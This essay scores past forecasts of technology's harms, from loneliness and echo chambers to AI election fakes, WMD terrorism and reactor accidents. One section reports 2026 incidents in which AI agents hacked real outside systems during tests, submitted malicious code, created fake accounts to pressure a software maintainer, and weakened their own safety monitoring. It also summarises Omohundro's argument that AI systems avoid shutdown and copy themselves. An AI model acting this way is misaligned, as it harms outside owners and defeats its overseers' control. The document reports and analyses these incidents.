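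The time American adults spend with friends in person also fell, from about an hour a day in 2003 to 20 minutes in 2020, according to the US Surgeon General's 2023 report on loneliness. The pandemic explains part of the drop, but the decline began well before it.

In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the research did not show that social media had changed adolescents' health across the population, though it did not conclude that social media was safe. Australia barred children under 16 from the main platforms in December 2025, but the law took effect everywhere at once, so researchers cannot compare Australian towns with and without the ban. The forecast of new kinds of depression still cannot be judged right or wrong. There is decent evidence of some harm, but estimates of its size range from trivial to most of the increase in depression.

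### Echo chambers, from Baran to Sunstein

Paul Baran, whose network design AT&T had turned down, worried about political division before the internet existed. In *On the Impact of the New Communications Media Upon Social Values*, a law journal essay, Baran (1969) noted that nearly every ideological group, from student radicals to the far-right John Birch Society, already had its own newspaper. He imagined enough television channels to keep each group "wholly occupied" and asked whether members of different groups would ever again be able to talk meaningfully to one another. He feared that a country could lose the shared experience that holds it together.

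Baran phrased much of this as questions and gave no date. But he made one firm claim, that it was becoming easier to create groups with "distinctly differing models of reality, without overlap". Elsewhere in the essay he wrongly thought electronic communication would make tall office buildings unnecessary, much as Wells had expected of the telephone.

Early internet researchers saw the same possibility. In a 1995 newspaper interview collected by Elon University, Kraut said the internet made it "more efficient to be parochial" but also exposed people to interests they would never have encountered at home. He was seeing both effects among the Pittsburgh families and did not know which would be stronger.

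Marshall Van Alstyne and Erik Brynjolfsson modeled the question mathematically in *Electronic Communities: Global Village or Cyberbalkans?* (1996). They assumed that people have limited attention. Suppose a woman has time for ten regular conversations, but only five people in her town share her politics. At least half her conversations will be with people who disagree with her. Once she can reach millions of people online, all ten can be with people who agree. But if she prefers variety, she can find more of it online than in her town. They therefore predicted division only if most people preferred those who shared their views.

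The legal scholar Cass Sunstein added a psychological argument in *Republic.com* (2001). In experiments, people who discuss a subject with others on their own side tend to come away with more extreme views. He argued that if readers used the internet to design a personal newspaper, they would encounter more extreme versions of their own opinions, and citizens would share fewer experiences and understand one another less.

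### How far people sorted themselves

In 2011, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro measured how much conservatives and liberals visited different news sites. On the sites the average conservative visited, the share of visitors who were conservative was 7.5 percentage points higher than on the sites the average liberal visited. The gap was 1.8 points for broadcast television news, about 10 for national newspapers and about 30 for the friends people trusted most. Most people who visited extreme sites also read the big mainstream ones.

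Those data were collected before most people got their news through social media feeds. A later study of Facebook found more sorting. In 2020 the median American user got just over half of what they saw from like-minded people, pages and groups, and about 15% from sources on the other side.

Smithsonian magazine's *TV Will Tear Us Apart* concluded that the lack of overlap Baran predicted had "long since become a reality". That goes too far, because most Americans' sources still overlap. The article itself quotes the political scientist Markus Prior, who found that heavy use of one-sided news might be limited to a small, politically active group and saw no firm evidence that partisan media made ordinary Americans more partisan.

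There is evidence that cable television, the medium closest to the one Baran had in mind, affected votes. Fox News reached about a fifth of American towns between 1996 and 2000. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan found that the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in those towns than in similar towns without the channel. That is enough to decide a close election, but it does not show that viewers and non-viewers could no longer talk to each other.

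### Older Americans and other countries

Americans have become more hostile to the other party. Surveys ask people to rate how warmly they feel toward each party from 0 to 100. In 1978 the average supporter rated their own party 27 points above the other, and by 2020 the gap was 56.

If the internet caused this, hostility should have grown fastest among the people who use it most. Levi Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro tested this in 2017 using nine measures of polarisation, including these ratings. On eight of the nine, polarisation grew more among Americans over 65 than among those aged 18 to 39, although older people were much less likely to use the internet or social media.

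The same economists later compared twelve rich countries over four decades. Hostility between parties grew fastest in the United States, grew more slowly in five other countries and fell in six, though people in all twelve had gone online. The American rise also began well before most homes had the internet.

These comparisons are evidence against the simple forecast that people who go online become more partisan than those who don't. They are weaker evidence against an indirect version, in which the internet also polarises people who don't use it. For example, a retired man who has never used Twitter may watch a cable host who takes stories from it and vote for a politician who writes speeches to suit it. If this polarised him, he would appear in the data as a polarised person who doesn't use the internet.

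In a 2017 natural experiment, Yphtach Lelkes, Gaurav Sood and Shanto Iyengar did find that better access to broadband increased hostility between America's political parties. They used differences in state rules about laying cables along public roads, which make broadband cheaper to build in some states than in others. Their result depends on the rules having no other connection with politics, which is hard to prove.

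### Why three months on Facebook cannot settle the question

Before the 2020 election, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, let outside academics help design experiments on users who had agreed to take part. In one, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut the like-minded content people saw by about a third for three months. In another, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the usual algorithmic feed with one that showed the newest posts first, which changed what people saw and cut the time they spent on the platforms. Neither change measurably affected polarisation, nor did staying off Facebook or Instagram for six weeks in Allcott's experiment.

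These are large, careful studies, and they are good evidence against the idea that feeds quickly turn moderate people into extremists. But the echo-chamber forecast was about decades, and a three-month experiment provides little evidence about it. The gap in party ratings grew by 29 points in 42 years, or about 0.7 points a year. Even if social media feeds had caused all of that growth at a steady rate, three months of exposure would account for only about 0.17 points on the 100-point scale, or roughly 0.006 standard deviations. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, about twenty times as large.

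Changing one participant's feed also left their friends, newspaper and member of Congress exposed to the old one. An experiment on individuals therefore cannot show what the country would have been like if nobody had ever had a feed.

Removing an influence may not undo what it has already done, either. In an experiment on X (formerly Twitter) in 2023, Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned users to one kind of feed or the other for seven weeks. People who switched from the newest-first feed to the algorithmic one moved towards conservative positions on several issues. People who switched the other way did not move back. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they went on following them after it was gone. (Neither switch affected how people felt about the other party.)

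Meta made emergency changes to its ordinary feed around the 2020 election, and Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues showed in 2024 that these changes reduced the amount of untrustworthy news users saw. The experiments that year therefore compared the new feeds with an unusually cautious version of the ordinary one.

When a short experiment does find an effect, the effect may not last. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reported in 2025 that showing X users fewer hostile political posts for ten days warmed their feelings towards the other party by about two points, roughly as much as those feelings change nationally in three years. Nobody knows whether the effect would last a month, let alone build up over ten years.

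American politics did become more divided, as Sunstein feared. But the evidence conflicts on whether the internet was responsible, and the best experiments are too short to settle the question, so we still can't tell whether he was right about the cause.

### The fakes that were going to swing the 2024 elections

Forecasts about AI and elections covered only the next few months and described a short chain of harm in which somebody would fabricate a video or recording, voters would believe it, and the wrong candidate would win. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum published a survey of 1,490 experts who ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. Its report stressed AI-made content and the many elections due in that period. In an Elon University poll that spring, 78% of American adults thought it likely that people would abuse AI to affect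 the outcome of the presidential election.

Two days before New Hampshire's primary in January 2024, thousands of voters got a phone call in a cloned version of President Biden's voice telling them not to vote. Biden still won easily. In Slovakia, a fake recording spread just before the 2023 election in which the opposition leader, Michal Šimečka, seemed to discuss how to rig the vote. His party lost by about five points, and many reports said the recording had swung the result. Nobody has shown that it changed enough votes to do so, and other explanations, such as public opinion on the war in Ukraine, are at least as plausible.

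Later counts found far fewer fakes than the warnings had suggested:

- The News Literacy Project, an American education charity, collected about 1,000 false claims about the 2024 US election. Roughly 6% involved generative AI.
- Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections that year.
- Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University went through 78 cases of election AI collected by *Wired* magazine. Half involved no intent to deceive, such as a candidate using AI to speak to voters in another language. Most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI.

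These counts miss some fakes, because fact-checkers see little of what people send in private messages and a convincing fake may never be listed. The counts also don't measure how many votes the fakes changed. Still, about 115,000 people in Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania would have had to switch sides to change the American result, and nobody has identified a fake that changed anywhere near that many votes.

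Regulators and AI companies acted on the warnings, but there is too little evidence that this prevented the predicted harm, so the forecast counts as a false alarm for 2024. American regulators banned AI voices in unsolicited robocalls within weeks of the New Hampshire case, and OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the candidates in the month before the election. But other image and voice tools with few restrictions were easy to get, so the refusals probably inconvenienced forgers more than they stopped them.

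Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about AI-made misinformation were overblown. There was already more misinformation than people wanted to read, they said, so making it easier to produce would not greatly increase how much they read. Their forecast was right for 2024, and it is one of the few in this section that gave a mechanism and was tested quickly.

### AI-made advertising in the 2026 midterms

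Two years later, AI-made material was widespread in American campaigns. "Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads" (Nieman Lab, November 2026) reported a count by Poynter, a journalism institute. That spending was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, and groups affiliated with the Republican Party were responsible for about 90% of the ads. The multiple is so large mainly because campaigns spent very little on such ads in 2024, an implied total of only about $60,000.

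Many of these ads were not the kind of fake people had feared. "Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads" (Fortune, October 2026) described uses ranging from replacing stock footage to a fabricated monologue by a Texas Senate candidate. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70% of them did not disclose it.

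Baran came surprisingly close to predicting this in 1969. He imagined a campaign that would hire an actor, give him a computer-written script based on the public's latest fears, and broadcast ten-second clips until the polls predicted victory. Campaigns can now use AI to generate the performer instead of hiring one.

None of these figures measures an effect on votes. Political advertising usually has small effects. In 2020, Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck combined 59 experiments and found that seeing a single ad moved people's choice of candidate by about 0.7 percentage points on average. If AI only makes the same kind of ad cheaper, its effect depends on how many more ads campaigns show and whether voters tire of them. A fabricated speech could do more damage than an ordinary ad, or it could backfire once people learned it was false.

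Comparing districts with many AI-made ads to districts with few would not settle this, because nearly all the money came from one side and campaigns spend most where the race is close. A better test would show randomly chosen voters the same message with and without the fabricated footage, then check how long any difference lasted.

AI might also influence voters by talking with them openly, which the warnings about fakes did not cover. In experiments that Hause Lin and colleagues published in 2025, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, which is more than most ads achieve. It persuaded them mostly by offering factual claims and evidence, some of which were wrong. But the participants had agreed to talk to it, and most voters have no reason to spend several minutes talking to a campaign's chatbot.

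Six of the eleven verdicts below are "undecidable". More time could settle the forecast about 2026 and perhaps the one about depression, but those about intelligence and institutions would first need an agreed measure.

| Forecast | Verdict | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| The internet would make people smarter by 2020 (81% of experts) | Undecidable | No agreed measure of "smarter" |
| Institutions would become much more responsive by 2020 (72% of respondents) | Undecidable | No agreed measure; the evidence conflicts |
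| The internet would not bring much greater tolerance by 2020 (56% of experts) | Right | Hate crimes and violence did not fall |
| The internet would be mostly good for respondents' own relationships (85%) | Undecidable | The 2020 review did not return to the question |
| The early home internet would make its users lonely | Wrong (false alarm) | Size; most of the harm faded |
| Life online would bring new kinds of depression (a 2009–10 respondent) | Undecidable | Cause; estimates of the harm vary widely |
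| Groups would have separate models of reality (Baran) | Partly right | Most people's sources still overlap |
| Like-minded groups online would deepen political division (Sunstein) | Undecidable | Cause; experiments are too short |
| AI-made fakes would swing the 2024 elections | Wrong (false alarm) | Size |
| Cheap AI fakes would not greatly increase misinformation (Simon and colleagues) | Right | Counts from 2024 |
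| AI-made media would swing elections, applied to the 2026 midterms | Undecidable | Wide use, but no measured effect on votes |

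## Forecasts of direct dangers: attacks, accidents and arms races

The warnings that AI-made fakes would swing the 2024 elections were a false alarm, even though they described a specific act, a date and a short path from the act to the harm. Forecasts of side effects are unusually poor only if forecasts of attacks and accidents are usually more accurate than these warnings were.

### A terrorist attack by the end of 2013

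In December 2008 the WMD Commission, which reported to the US Congress, forecast that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, unless the world acted "decisively and with great urgency". It thought a biological weapon more likely than a nuclear one. The Director of National Intelligence publicly agreed, according to the commission's *The Clock is Ticking* (2009).

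No large attack of this kind took place. In 2013 two Americans, acting separately, posted letters containing the poison ricin to President Obama and other officials, but nobody died. A sarin attack near Damascus that August killed hundreds of people, but the commission was writing about terrorists with biological or nuclear weapons. Sarin is a chemical weapon, and most investigators blame the Syrian army for the attack.

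Whether the ricin letters count depends on what the commission meant. One of its own members, Henry Sokolski, objected that the government estimate behind the forecast could be satisfied by a single letter bomb that killed one person, as the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings* reports. The chairman, Bob Graham, pointed out that the anthrax letters of 2001 had killed only five people but had cost billions of dollars. (American law is looser still. Prosecutors charged the surviving Boston Marathon bomber with using a weapon of mass destruction, which in his case was a pressure cooker.)

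The commission's leaders later made clear that they meant a much bigger attack. In the WMD Commission's *Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism* (2010), they wrote that the likely attack would "fundamentally change the character of life for the world's democracies". By that standard, the forecast was a false alarm.

The forecast might be defended by pointing to the word "unless", since people who act on a warning can prevent what it predicts. But in the same document the leaders gave the government an F for its ability to respond to a biological attack, and wrote that the risk had kept growing. They did credit President Obama with progress on nuclear weapons, which they had considered the less likely danger.

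A better defence of the forecast is that "more likely than not" could mean 51%, and a forecaster who says 51% expects to be wrong almost half the time. But nobody can tell how the commission arrived at its estimate. It listed four grounds, including terrorists' interest in these weapons and the spread of biotechnology, but none of them implies a particular probability. The Cato Institute's *Predicting Alarmism* criticises the original report for running to more than 100 pages without explaining the estimate.

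### Expert odds after September 11

Other experts were also pessimistic about terrorism in those years. In 2006 *Foreign Policy* magazine asked 116 of them, most of whom had worked in government, whether an attack on the scale of 11 September 2001 would happen in the United States by the end of 2011. 70% thought it likely and another 9% were certain (Mueller 2012), but no such attack happened.

Mueller, a political scientist, argues that one dramatic event had persuaded experts that more would follow, and that predicting disaster is safe because people forget the predictions that fail. He is probably right about most of this, but the danger was real. In August 2006 British police arrested a group that planned to blow up several airliners on their way to North America. If the plot had succeeded, it could have killed well over a thousand people, and the experts' predictions would have looked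 much better.

A survey by Senator Richard Lugar, *The Lugar Survey On Proliferation Threats and Responses* (2005), is more useful because it collected probabilities. Eighty-five specialists estimated the risk of several kinds of attack anywhere in the world. Their median estimate for a nuclear attack was 10% within five years and 20% within ten. For a radiological attack, which spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, it was 25% and 40%.

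Neither attack had happened by 2015, but even if the chance of an attack is 25%, the most likely outcome is no attack. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) was therefore mistaken when it suggested in late 2009 that 2010 would have to be gruesome for the five-year estimates to be valid. A 20% forecast of something that does not happen gets a Brier score of 0.04, which is quite good. A 1% forecast would have scored better, but one ten-year period cannot show which forecaster understood the danger.

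Terrorists do attack dangerous targets, though usually with limited effect. *50 Years of Terrorism against the Nuclear Industry* counts 91 attacks on nuclear plants, transport and scientists between 1970 and 2020, which together killed 19 people.

### Martin Rees, Steven Pinker and the origin of Covid-19

The British astronomer Martin Rees offered to bet that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a disaster with a million casualties within a six-month period starting by the end of 2020. The psychologist Steven Pinker accepted the bet in 2017, for $400. They explained their reasons in a joint article, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021).

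Pinker argued that any specific, extreme kind of event that has never happened before is unlikely. He added that few people want senseless destruction and even fewer could engineer a virus. Rees replied that the overall danger comes mostly from rare, extreme events, so a long run of good years proves little. He also worried about accidents, for which there is a possible precedent. Many virologists think the influenza strain that reappeared in 1977 came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, and it may have killed about 700,000 people.

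Covid-19 then caused far more than a million casualties before the deadline. The terms excluded natural pandemics, so the outcome of the bet depended on where the virus came from. In January 2021 most experts thought it had jumped from animals to people, which would have made Pinker the winner, but he and Rees agreed to wait for better evidence.

In 2022 Rees and Pinker agreed that Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two of eleven named public health agencies had stated that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. The journalist Matt Ridley, who favours the leak theory, complained that most of these agencies had never offered a view and probably never would, so he expected Pinker to win. When the deadline passed, fewer than two of the agencies had endorsed the theory.

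By then Pinker himself put the probability of a leak at 60%, and Rees also thought the odds had shifted towards one. In *Betting men*, Pinker (2024) defended the arrangement by arguing that a bet needs a fixed criterion and a deadline, even if the bettors keep changing their minds. That is reasonable for a bet, but it does not settle whether Rees's forecast was correct.

Official opinion has since divided further. In January 2025 the CIA said, with low confidence, that a laboratory origin was more likely. That June, a World Health Organization advisory group concluded that the available evidence favoured an animal origin, but that it could not rule out a laboratory leak without information China had withheld. Carlson (2026), in *Animal spillover?*, reported that the release of the American health official Anthony Fauci's diaries had revived the argument again.

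The forecast can't be judged right or wrong, because an event of the predicted size happened at the predicted time and only its cause is in doubt. Several intelligence agencies have failed to establish that cause, even though attribution is supposed to be easy when few steps separate a technology from the harm.

### One core melt in 20,000 reactor-years

In the early 1970s, engineers estimating the risk of a nuclear accident had almost no accidents to count. The Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States, paid for a study led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT. American commercial reactors had then run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel, according to study text reproduced by CCNR, a Canadian campaign group. That record could rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one such accident per 67 reactor-years.

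The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes an earlier estimate, made in 1957 and based on a poll of experts, that an accident capable of killing 3,400 people had about a one-in-a-million chance per reactor each year. The commission admitted at the time that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

Rasmussen's team used fault trees instead. An engineer starts with the accident, works back to every combination of failures that could cause it, and multiplies the probabilities of the failures in each combination. Suppose a reactor overheats only if a pump and its backup both fail, and each fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps will fail together once in 10,000 attempts. But if there is also a 1-in-1,000 chance of a flood that stops both pumps, the true risk is about 11 in 10,000, and an engineer who overlooks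 the flood will underestimate the risk by a factor of eleven.

The study, published in 1975, estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. Its charts allowed for error by a factor of five in either direction. A review committee thought the true uncertainty was greater, and in January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over as regulator, withdrew its support for the study's summary.

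Two months later, about half the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident revived the study's reputation, as NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) recounts. Regulators had worried mainly about a large pipe suddenly breaking, but Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and operators' mistakes were more dangerous. At Three Mile Island a valve stuck open and the operators, misreading the situation, cut back the emergency cooling water. Very little radiation escaped. The team had expected that too, estimating that most core melts would kill few people or none.

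The study's estimated rate of core melts was probably too low. American power reactors have now run for more than 4,000 reactor-years and had one core melt, compared with the 0.2 expected at the study's rate. If that rate were right, the chance of at least one melt would be about 18%, so this could be bad luck. Reactors worldwide have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years and had three such accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima), compared with one expected. The chance of three or more at the study's rate would be about 8%. But the study did not cover Chernobyl's Soviet design, and counting melted cores instead of accidents would give five, because three reactors melted at Fukushima.

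At Fukushima a tsunami flooded backup generators for several reactors at once, much as in the example of the two pumps. The NRC later listed failures with a common cause among the dangers that engineers had recognised less well in 1975. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* adds that risk calculations assume plants follow the safety rules, although the plants report more than a thousand violations a year.

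Still, the study's estimate was within about a factor of five of the record, and its team had identified the most likely kind of accident before one happened. None of the side-effect forecasts in the earlier sections gave an error range. The engineers had the advantage of being able to test pumps and valves separately, which nobody can do with the parts of a family or an electorate.

### Hansen and Tickner's 88 alleged false alarms

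Critics of regulation often argue that governments waste money on dangers that turn out to be imaginary. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), tested this by collecting 88 environmental and health warnings that other writers had called false or exaggerated. They counted a case as a false positive only if it met two conditions:

- A government had taken regulatory action against the suspected risk.
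- Later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk was not real.

Only four of the 88 qualified. In 1971 American officials encouraged farmers to plant extra maize because they expected a crop disease to return. In 1976 they tried to vaccinate the whole country against a swine flu epidemic that never came. In 1977 they required warning labels on saccharin, an artificial sweetener. They were also slow to permit food irradiation.

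The swine flu case shows how a sensible forecast can fail. A soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey had died of a virus resembling the one behind the 1918 pandemic. New flu strains had usually appeared in small numbers at the end of one season and returned as an epidemic in the next. The government set aside $135 million for vaccines. About 40 million people got the injection, and some died or became seriously ill because of it. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus spread, but officials thought distribution would take too long.

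About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain. The evidence for another third was still uncertain. The rest were mostly alarms that no government had acted on, cases where critics had considered only one of several dangers, and cases where removing one risk would have created another.

The figure of four out of 88 understates how common false alarms are. Hansen and Tickner favour precaution, and their chapter appeared in a European Environment Agency series that argues for it. More importantly, their definition excludes false warnings that governments ignored. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism was a false alarm by the definition used here. It is on their list but not among the four, because no government stopped the vaccinations.

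Uncertain cases can also change category. Hansen and Tickner classed the link between mobile phones and brain cancer as uncertain, but in 2024 a large review commissioned by the World Health Organization found that phones probably do not cause brain cancer. Of the cases they considered settled by evidence, about 29 were real and four, or roughly one in eight, were false alarms.

We cannot apply even that figure to warnings in general, because the list contains only warnings that somebody had already attacked as false. The list does show that people who look for false alarms often pick real dangers by mistake. A warning about a chemical is also easier to check than most forecasts of social change, since researchers can test the chemical on animals or compare exposed and unexposed people.

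### The Franck Report and the nuclear arms race

In June 1945, a month before the first nuclear test, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory wrote a memorandum to the US government. The physicist James Franck chaired the group, which included Leo Szilard and Glenn Seaborg. They wanted to discourage a surprise nuclear attack on Japan, and most of their argument was a forecast.

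Franck's group reasoned that the United States could not keep its monopoly. Scientists in other countries already knew the basic physics, and no government could control all the world's uranium. Once people knew that a bomb was possible, every great power would fear being attacked with one and would want its own. Without an international agreement, an arms race would start no later than the morning after the first demonstration. The group thought that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten years to draw level.

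The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the Franck Report. It tested a true hydrogen bomb in 1955, three years after the United States, but its stockpile did not match the American one in size until the late 1970s. Franck's group forecast this much better than the people in charge. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build a bomb. In July 1949, a month before the test, the CIA still considered 1953 the most likely date.

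Soviet scientists got some help from stolen designs, which the memorandum did not mention, but historians generally think spying saved them only a year or two. The forecast was right about the direction and timing, and mostly right about the cause.

An arms race is a structural effect by Shah and colleagues' definition, because it arises from several governments reacting to one another, even though each may be acting sensibly. So a structural forecast can be as precise as a forecast of an attack. But Franck's group had to predict the behaviour of only a few governments, which had strong and obvious reasons to act, and the group knew the technology from building it. Forecasters of the telephone or television had to consider millions of users with many different motives.

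The group was less successful at forecasting the direct danger. It wrote that the arms race was likely to lead to a war, in which the United States would be at a disadvantage because of its crowded cities. More than 80 years later, the powers have had some frightening moments but no nuclear war. The forecast cannot be scored because the group did not say when the war would happen.

Later experts also expected more countries to acquire nuclear weapons than did. When Lugar asked how many would do so within 20 years, 60 of the 63 people who answered said at least two, and the median answer was six. By 2025 only North Korea had acquired them. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and sanctions, negotiations and air strikes held back Iran, but even without those efforts the total would probably have been well below six.

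### The 2018 report on malicious uses of AI

In February 2018, Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and 24 colleagues published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which described attacks that AI might make possible within about five years. They expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper, allow new ones, and make attacks more precise and harder to trace. Most of their scenarios describe what "could" happen. Such statements count as forecasts here, as they did for the 1982 study of home computer networks.

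**Fraud and phishing.** Brundage and colleagues correctly forecast that criminals would automate messages tailored to each victim and imitate the voices of people the victim knew. In 2019 thieves used what appeared to be a cloned voice to take about €220,000 from a British energy company. By early 2023 chatbots could write fluent fraudulent emails in many languages. When Fred Heiding and colleagues sent such emails to volunteers in a 2024 test, 54% clicked the link, the same share as for emails written by human experts.

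**Hacking.** They also expected AI to find weaknesses in software and carry out attacks with little human help. They were partly right, but it took longer than five years. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80–90% of the work. Only a few of the attacks succeeded.

**Physical attacks.** In one scenario, assassins hide a bomb in an office-cleaning robot, which explodes when it recognises a finance minister's face. In others, terrorists turn self-driving cars or swarms of small drones into weapons. Militants used commercial drones in these years, but people usually steered them, and no well-documented terrorist attack before 2023 depended on AI. The forecast timing was wrong, and armies adopted AI-guided drones much faster than terrorists did.

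**Politics.** The forecast that governments would use AI to watch dissidents was right but easy to make, because China was already doing this in Xinjiang. In 2019, Human Rights Watch examined a police app used there that flagged people for behaviour such as using too much electricity. Brundage and colleagues also correctly forecast convincing fake recordings of politicians, though these did not swing the 2024 elections.

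Overall, the forecasts were good on attacks that need only a computer and poor on those that need hardware in the right place. Some of the successes are less impressive because they extended what criminals and governments were already doing. The forecasts deliberately excluded accidents and AI systems that cause unintended harm.

### AI agents that entered outside systems

Other writers had been warning about that danger for decades. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, whose forecast of mass unemployment had been a false alarm, wrote that people should be sure a machine's purpose was the one they really wanted, because they might not be able to interfere in time. In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued more specifically that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Without special precautions, he wrote, even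 a chess-playing robot "will try to break into other machines and make copies of itself".

In 2026 AI agents did break into other machines. Anthropic's "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (September 2026) described four cases in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they had done.

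A test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, went wrong that July. "Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident" (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) reported that a Claude model had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. It then replayed the scenario and told the model plainly that the target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, even though it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful.

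By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents ("OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...", Fortune, October 2026). It later described two more, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring ("OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring", ABC News, October 2026). OpenAI said the agents might have been harmlessly over-persistent, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

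Omohundro's forecast was partly right. Eighteen years after he wrote, capable systems with goals did enter other people's computers with little regard for the owners. The replayed British test is the best evidence for him, because a simple misunderstanding about the simulation cannot explain it. But the cause he gave fits the evidence less well. In the Anthropic cases, the models were carrying out the hacking tasks they had been given, against the wrong targets, and there is no sign that they were trying to acquire resources or copy themselves for some further purpose. The agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring came closer to what he described.

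These cases also occurred under unusual conditions. The British institute had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking and left its internet access on. Nobody has published the total number of test runs, so the failure rate is unknown. The incidents confirm that this kind of failure happens, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it will cause the very large disasters some of the same writers predicted.

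### Occurrence, timing and size

| Forecast | Verdict | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorist attack with a weapon of mass destruction by 2013 (US commission) | Wrong (false alarm) | Size |
| Another attack on the scale of 2001 in the US by 2011 (79% of experts) | Wrong (false alarm) | Size |
| 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years (Lugar's experts) | Undecidable | One period cannot test it |
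| At least two more nuclear-armed countries by 2025 (60 of 63 experts) | Wrong | Size |
| A million casualties from bioterror or bioerror by 2020 (Rees) | Undecidable | Cause |
| One core melt in 20,000 reactor-years (Rasmussen) | Partly right | Rate probably too low |
| A nuclear arms race within a few years (Franck) | Right | Direction, timing and cause |
| The arms race would probably lead to war (Franck) | Undecidable | No date |
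| AI-assisted phishing and voice fraud by 2023 (Brundage and colleagues) | Right | Direction and timing |
| Largely automated hacking by 2023 (Brundage and colleagues) | Partly right | Timing |
| Terrorist attacks using AI-guided machines by 2023 (Brundage and colleagues) | Wrong | Timing |
| AI surveillance of dissidents by 2023 (Brundage and colleagues) | Right | Already under way |
| Convincing fake recordings of politicians by 2023 (Brundage and colleagues) | Right | Direction |
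| AI systems would break into other machines (Omohundro) | Partly right | Cause |

Forecasters of direct dangers were best at predicting what kinds of event would happen. Most of the kinds they described have happened at least once, including core melts, voice fraud and break-ins by AI agents. They were worse at predicting how much harm these events would do, and except for Rasmussen's team they usually overestimated it. Their record on timing was mixed. Franck's group was accurate to within about a year, but two other forecasts each predicted a huge terrorist attack that did not happen by the date given.

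Forecasts of direct dangers came true more often than others partly because of how they were worded. A forecast that some kind of attack will happen comes true the first time anyone carries one out, whereas a forecast that television will make people passive comes true only if millions of viewers change. If the test were harm on a national scale, most of the successes in the table would no longer count as successes.

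Very large disasters are also too rare to show who is good at predicting them. Suppose one expert gives a 50% chance of a catastrophic attack in each five-year period, and another gives 10%. After five quiet years, the evidence favours the second expert by only 1.8 to 1 (0.9 ÷ 0.5). Reaching about 19 to 1 would take 25 years without an attack. Reactors provide far more data, but even three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years favour a rate five times Rasmussen's over his own by only about 2.3 to 1.

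## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The verdicts so far cover 71 forecasts. Of these, 57 are about side effects on society and 14 about attacks, accidents and arms races.

### The forecasts by technology and by type of effect

| Technology | Right | Partly right | Wrong | Undecidable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Motor car | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
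| Television | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 11 |
| Automation and AI at work | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Home computer networks | 3 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 14 |
| Internet and social media | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| AI-made election fakes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **All side effects** | 8 | 15 | 20 | 14 | 57 |
| **Attacks, accidents and arms races** | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 14 |

These forecasts are not a random sample. Some come from documents that survive in full, others are included because people still argue about them, and nine of the rows come from a single study. The totals show patterns among these forecasts but don't measure how often forecasters in general are right.

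Excluding the undecidable cases, 23 of 43 forecasts of side effects (53%) were at least partly right, compared with 7 of 11 forecasts of direct dangers (64%). The gap is too small to mean much, since changing two verdicts on direct dangers would reverse it. The three forecasts about AI-made fakes could also count as direct dangers, because they describe a short chain of harm. The figures would then be 54% and 62%.

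The same 57 forecasts can be sorted by the part of life they concern.

| Type of effect | Right | Partly right | Wrong | Undecidable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family, friends and leisure | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 14 |
| Politics and news | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
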